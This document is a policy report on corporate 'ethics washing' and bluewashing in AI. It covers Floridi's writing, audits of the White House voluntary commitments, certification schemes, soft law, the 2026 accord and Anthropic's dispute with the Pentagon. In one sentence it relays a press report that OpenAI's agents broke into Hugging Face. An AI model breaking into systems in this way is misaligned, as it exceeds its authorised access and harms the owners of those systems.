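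Floridi called bluewashing the digital version of greenwashing. Seele and Schultz argue that machinewashing is more than a digital version of greenwashing. They say that AI has spread quickly into very different uses and has fewer watchdogs than the environment does. Its harms are also harder to see. An oil spill, for example, attracts more attention than a leak of private data. Outsiders often cannot inspect the software, which may change with an update or produce results that its designers did not intend.

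Most of these are differences of degree, and they explain why machinewashing is hard to detect more than why it is a different kind of deception from greenwashing. Lobbying doesn't separate the two either, because Seele and Schultz include it in their list of greenwashing practices. The stronger arguments for a distinction are that software can change after someone has assessed it and that an AI system, unlike a polluting factory, can itself mislead its users, for example by imitating a human.

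Floridi had placed his longer-term hopes on certification, but software that changes is a particular problem for it. A seal awarded to one version of a hiring tool may reassure employers about a later version that ranks women lower. Seele and Schultz warn that AI certificates, like eco-labels, can mislead when nobody adequately controls them. They think companies are unlikely to publish their code voluntarily, and that it is more feasible to use independent auditors or a state body that assesses high-risk AI, modelled on aviation certification. Governments could also make disclosure compulsory.

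### A board between the company and its critics

*Ethics as a Service* tried to make voluntary ethics harder to fake. Morley and colleagues had found that almost all tools for turning principles into practice were either too flexible or too strict. A tool that is too flexible lets a company choose whichever meaning of "fair" suits it, while one that is too strict imposes a single meaning even where society has not agreed on one, or where a hospital and a school need different ones. Many tools could also detect bias without helping developers correct it, and developers tended to treat them as a one-off formality.

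Audits did not solve the problem, because outside auditors often arrive after release and may lack access to the system, while a company's own auditors have a conflict of interest. Morley and colleagues looked to cloud computing for a compromise. In "software as a service", the provider runs everything and the customer can change little. In "infrastructure as a service", as they describe it, the customer has complete control. In "platform as a service", which lies between the two, the provider supplies the foundations and customers build their own applications on them.

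Translated into ethics, the compromise divides the work between an independent board, with members from several disciplines, and the company's employees. The board has three tasks:

1. It develops an ethical code through discussion with the people whom the company's systems may affect, who must be able to influence the design.
2. It sets a procedure for checking whether the company is developing the right system, whether it is developing it in the right way, and whether the system still works properly in use. It also supplies a range of tools that have proved effective.
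3. It regularly audits the conduct of the whole company as well as the finished product.

The employees decide what each principle means for their system, choose among the board's tools and apply them. They publicly document each decision, who made it, when and why. At the fictional hiring firm, the staff could still choose a measure of fairness, but they would have to defend the choice publicly, and the board would examine how they had applied it.

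Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, was trying out part of the scheme, using an ethics board, consultations and a framework of principles, questions and technical tools. Morley and colleagues did not claim that it worked. They left open how to choose board members, whether to pay them, and whether a board that designs the procedure should also audit it. The procedure was supposed to include a way to shut down a system that breached the principles, but they had not settled who would decide to stop developing a harmful system. This gap is serious because a board that cannot stop anything may be the kind of powerless advisory group described in Floridi's 2019 definition. The scheme is also voluntary, so the companies most inclined to bluewash can stay out of it.

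### Floridi turns to law

In another 2021 article, Floridi declared that the era of self-regulation was over. He had often argued for self-regulation, and he still thought it had been worth trying because companies could have acted faster than legislators and prepared for future laws. He dated the era's coming of age to 2014, when Google set up an advisory council on the European court ruling about the right to be forgotten. He was a member of the council and believed the project had some success.

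The years that followed disappointed Floridi. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, a firm was found to have harvested data from millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Google set up an AI council in 2019, which he had thought a good idea at the time but now called "blatantly ill-conceived". He wrote that the hundreds of codes and manifestos on AI exposed self-regulation "in all its embarrassing vacuity" and left a widespread impression of bluewashing. Facebook's Oversight Board, established in 2020, had in his view come too late. Floridi knew some of these episodes from the inside, which makes him a good witness to how companies treated their advisers, but a few prominent cases cannot show that self-regulation failed throughout the industry.

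Floridi concluded that law should replace self-regulation, "the sooner, the better". The European Union already had its data protection regulation and was preparing the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He expected legal compliance and penalties to succeed where voluntary rules had never really taken hold.

This was a clear change from 2019, when Floridi described self-regulation as one of the main valuable tools for making policy. The 2019 paper also emphasised misjudgement and recommended better information, whereas in 2021 he blamed the attitudes and behaviour of company leaders, which he called "just too deeply rooted". If he is right, telling executives more about ethics will not be enough.

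Some of Floridi's views stayed the same. He had already said in 2019 that self-regulation could not replace the law, so he gave up only his confidence in it as a supplement. He continued to defend soft ethics, giving the example of paying employees more than the legal minimum. He did not regret working with industry on the Commission's expert group, which he thought had provided the ethical framework for the AI Act. He repeated his definition of bluewashing unchanged and still proposed no penalty for it. In 2026 he still listed bluewashing separately from ethics lobbying.

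## Testing ethical claims and voluntary promises, 2023 to 2026

Companies continued to advertise ethics teams and sign voluntary commitments after Floridi turned towards law. Outsiders still had to decide which of these claims to believe, and from 2023 researchers had more and more promises to check.

### What would happen if the office closed

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose a test for corporate ethics offices. Under their definition, an organisation is ethics washing when it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act in ways that match the signal closely enough. They leave out purpose, which is part of Floridi's definition of bluewashing, because outsiders can't observe it. They do not settle how close the match must be, but suggest that the size of the mismatch and the harm it could do should both count.

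An ethics office is symbolic, in their sense, if the organisation advertises it as promoting ethical values and it does not in fact promote them. Its staff may be sincere and give thoughtful advice that nobody follows. What separates a serious office from a symbolic one is power, and they take their account of power from a 1971 theory in organisation research. A unit has power if it meets three conditions:

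- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, for instance by influencing whether a risky system goes on sale.
- The organisation cannot easily replace it, because its staff know things that nobody else there knows.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with other units' work and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation.

The office is more than cosmetic if other teams depend on its decisions, because those decisions then constrain them. Google's 2019 council would have failed this test, since its members were unpaid outsiders whose advice the developers could ignore. The fictional hiring firm's advisory board also fails, since the firm could dissolve it without delaying any of its work.

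To apply the test, an investigator might ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused one, what its budget is, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees are free to criticise the company. A record of refused or altered projects is stronger evidence than a description of the office's duties, which any company can write. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer such questions in good faith. If it doesn't answer, or responds with a link to its publicity, there is reason to suspect ethics washing, though later evidence could overturn the suspicion.

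The centrality condition seems too strict. An office that blocks two launches a year constrains the developers, but closing it might speed the company up. Closing it would disrupt the company only if somebody else insisted on the reviews. Biddle and colleagues accept that an office needs this kind of pressure from customers, governments or powerful people inside the company, and that the pressure is hard to sustain. They also accept that a powerful office can still serve ethics washing if it has too few staff, waives its reviews when a deadline is near, or helps to hide misconduct.

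An ethics office can also lose power it once had. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for ethical oversight that still exists formally but has little effect on decisions. Competition may shorten the time for review, or reviewers may have no way to take an objection higher. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports. This evidence can illustrate the pattern but cannot prove that competition caused it. Suppression can occur without an intention to deceive, but it becomes bluewashing if the company keeps advertising an office it knows has lost its authority.

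### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

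In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to answer that question from outside the companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

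Companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
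|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies made no systems that generate sound or images and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. The bottom row concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results, because they score Palantir at zero in one place and at 100 per cent in another. In both cases, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

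One indicator comes close to the test for ethics offices. It credited a company with empowering its trust and safety team only if the company named the team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models.

Some scores were generous because the promises were vague. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also have no baseline, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 gets the same credit as one that began because of its promise.

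### What a missing document proves

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public document. Suppose two companies publish nothing about who can handle their model weights. The first limits access to 20 employees, while the second gives access to its whole staff. Both score zero, but only the second has broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

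A broken promise is bluewashing only if the company used it for show. But signing a commitment at the White House is a public claim, and it remains unsubstantiated if the company never provides evidence for it. If an investigator asks for that evidence, refusing is more suspicious than failing to volunteer it, although a security team might reasonably refuse a journalist and show an independent auditor everything.

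Critics have a stronger case when a company says it has kept a promise but its own evidence does not support the claim. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. These claims may reflect a convenient reading of vague wording more than an attempt to mislead. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports.

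### From "ethics" to "safety"

Critics who look for ethical language may be looking for the wrong words. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, published in January 2026, covers OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers counted terms for 75 concepts in 424 articles on the company's website and in its research publications, used a computer to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

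Of the web articles, 16 (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it only once. In 2024 the website articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title had included it. Ethics appeared in 17 per cent of the research publications, usually in passing.

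The researchers conclude that there was significant ethics washing, but their evidence concerns vocabulary and cannot support a conclusion about conduct. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour may be ethical work even if it is not described as ethics. OpenAI also had the highest score for documented conduct in the White House study, despite almost never mentioning ethics. Biddle and colleagues count judgements about what is "safe enough" as ethical ones, so by their account a misleading safety claim would still be ethics washing. Anyone checking OpenAI's promises should therefore look at what it says about safety.

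### Certificates and green claims

Certification was Floridi's longer-term remedy. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is now the main international AI standard against which organisations can be certified. It covers management processes, requiring an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, and keep improving its procedures. Certification does not establish that any particular product is fair. The hiring firm might earn the certificate for handling bias complaints in an orderly way, and employers might mistake it for proof that the software treats women equally. The engineering association IEEE runs a smaller scheme, CertifAIEd, that does assess products.

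The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, goes further by requiring a conformity assessment before a high-risk system enters the market. The assessment covers the system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management. The act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but providers of this software carry out the assessment themselves. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, which partly addresses Seele and Schultz's worry about certificates for software that changes.

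There is little evidence yet that any of this works. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have been studied as much as the environmental standard ISO 14001. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools.

The EU now has more specific rules for environmental claims, on which Floridi modelled his concept. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans vague claims to consumers such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part, and sustainability labels that are not based on a certification scheme or established by a public authority. A separate proposal, which would have required companies to have green claims independently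 verified before advertising them, stalled in June 2025. The directive's definition of a sustainability label includes social characteristics, so the ban might cover a "fair AI" badge that a company awards itself. But the directive protects consumers, so it may not cover the hiring firm, which sells to employers.

### Declarations that lose their force

Governments also make promises that nobody enforces. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), Floridi argues that they have made so many about AI that each new one counts for less. He compares this to printing money without producing more goods. The first declaration on a subject may create a consensus and the second may strengthen it, but if no binding rule has followed by the tenth or twentieth, another declaration mainly shows that the system is stuck.

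Three things weaken the promises over time. People stop paying attention when every summit is called historic. Disappointment with one institution spreads to others. The companies' incentives stay the same, because taking part requires little of them and refusing looks bad. Floridi's shepherd, unlike the boy who cries wolf in Aesop's fable, is telling the truth, but the villagers have learned that nobody will do anything about the wolf.

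Floridi thinks toothless declarations can be worse than none. The public assumes that somebody is in charge, campaigners spend their limited time on drafting, and politicians can answer a demand for legislation by pointing to the latest text. Such declarations also give cover to bluewashing and lobbying, since they look the same whether negotiators tried in good faith and failed or a powerful company wanted them weak.

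He does not object to all soft law, meaning declarations and guidelines that are not legally binding. "Iterative" soft law leads towards binding rules, as decades of non-binding privacy frameworks led to Europe's data protection regulation. "Substitutive" soft law takes the place of binding rules. He offers four indicators for telling which kind a text is while negotiators are still drafting it:

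- a sunset clause or a mechanism for review
- an explicit role in preparing a binding instrument, with a specific timeline
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- some duty to monitor or report, however small

A text with none of these four features is almost certainly substitutive, but one with all four may still fail if political will collapses. Floridi judges the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi to be substitutive. The OECD's AI principles are arguably iterative, because they have a peer review system and influenced the AI Act.

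Floridi writes that showing that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would disprove his argument. The AI Act is a difficult case for him because it followed the many sets of principles he complained about in 2019. He counts it as iterative and explains such successes by conditions that are mostly missing internationally, including a dominant regulator. His explanation may be right, but he supports it with a few historical cases and an analogy with research on repeated warnings. A proper test would compare many declarations and count how often law followed.

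### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company would adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of this. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump said, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody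 had announced a way to enforce it.

Floridi's paper does not discuss the accord. This report applies his indicators to it below, relying on press accounts of the accord's terms.

| Indicator | Reported terms | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause or review | None reported | Apparently not |
| Path to binding rules, with a timeline | It "may make sense to codify these steps" over time; no date reported | No |
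| Specific responsibilities | Each company has controls, an auditor and a board committee to arrange | Yes |
| Monitoring or reporting | Auditors' reports go to the board committee; no public reports mentioned | Yes, inside the company |

The accord meets two of the four indicators, and Floridi gives no firm rule for a mixed result. He calls the indicators necessary, which would make the missing timeline decisive, but he is more flexible about the OECD principles. The political context suggests that the accord is a substitute for law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, but Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The companies had also said their 2023 promises would last until regulation arrived.

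The new promises are at least more precise about who should check what. Duball also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the board might get a company to take such a warning seriously. But if companies keep the audit reports private, anyone who repeats the White House study will again depend on what they choose to publish.

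### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how insisting on a principle can bring a company into conflict with the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

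The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

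Floridi discussed the dispute in a University of Bergen interview, *Restoration is possible, but not by nostalgia*. The interviewer said that OpenAI had accepted the terms Anthropic refused. Floridi more carefully said that the work went to companies whose red lines might look similar on paper but that relied more on existing law and on how they deployed their systems. He thought it would take a few years to learn whether those safeguards would hold.

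He mainly argued that voluntary ethics lasts only as long as the market conditions that allow it. If the state will pay a premium for unrestricted use, he said, "voluntary restraint is selected against", whatever the character of any one company. He recommended procurement rules, compulsory audits, statutory limits, competition law and independent oversight.

Anthropic did the opposite of bluewashing on this promise, because it accepted a loss to keep it. That is little evidence about its other promises. One lost contract also does not show that the market eliminates restrained companies, and by late September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government could also put more pressure on Anthropic than an ordinary customer, who can take business elsewhere but cannot declare a supplier a security risk. Floridi's remedy is harder to apply here because the government that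 would have to put the limits into law is the customer that refused them.
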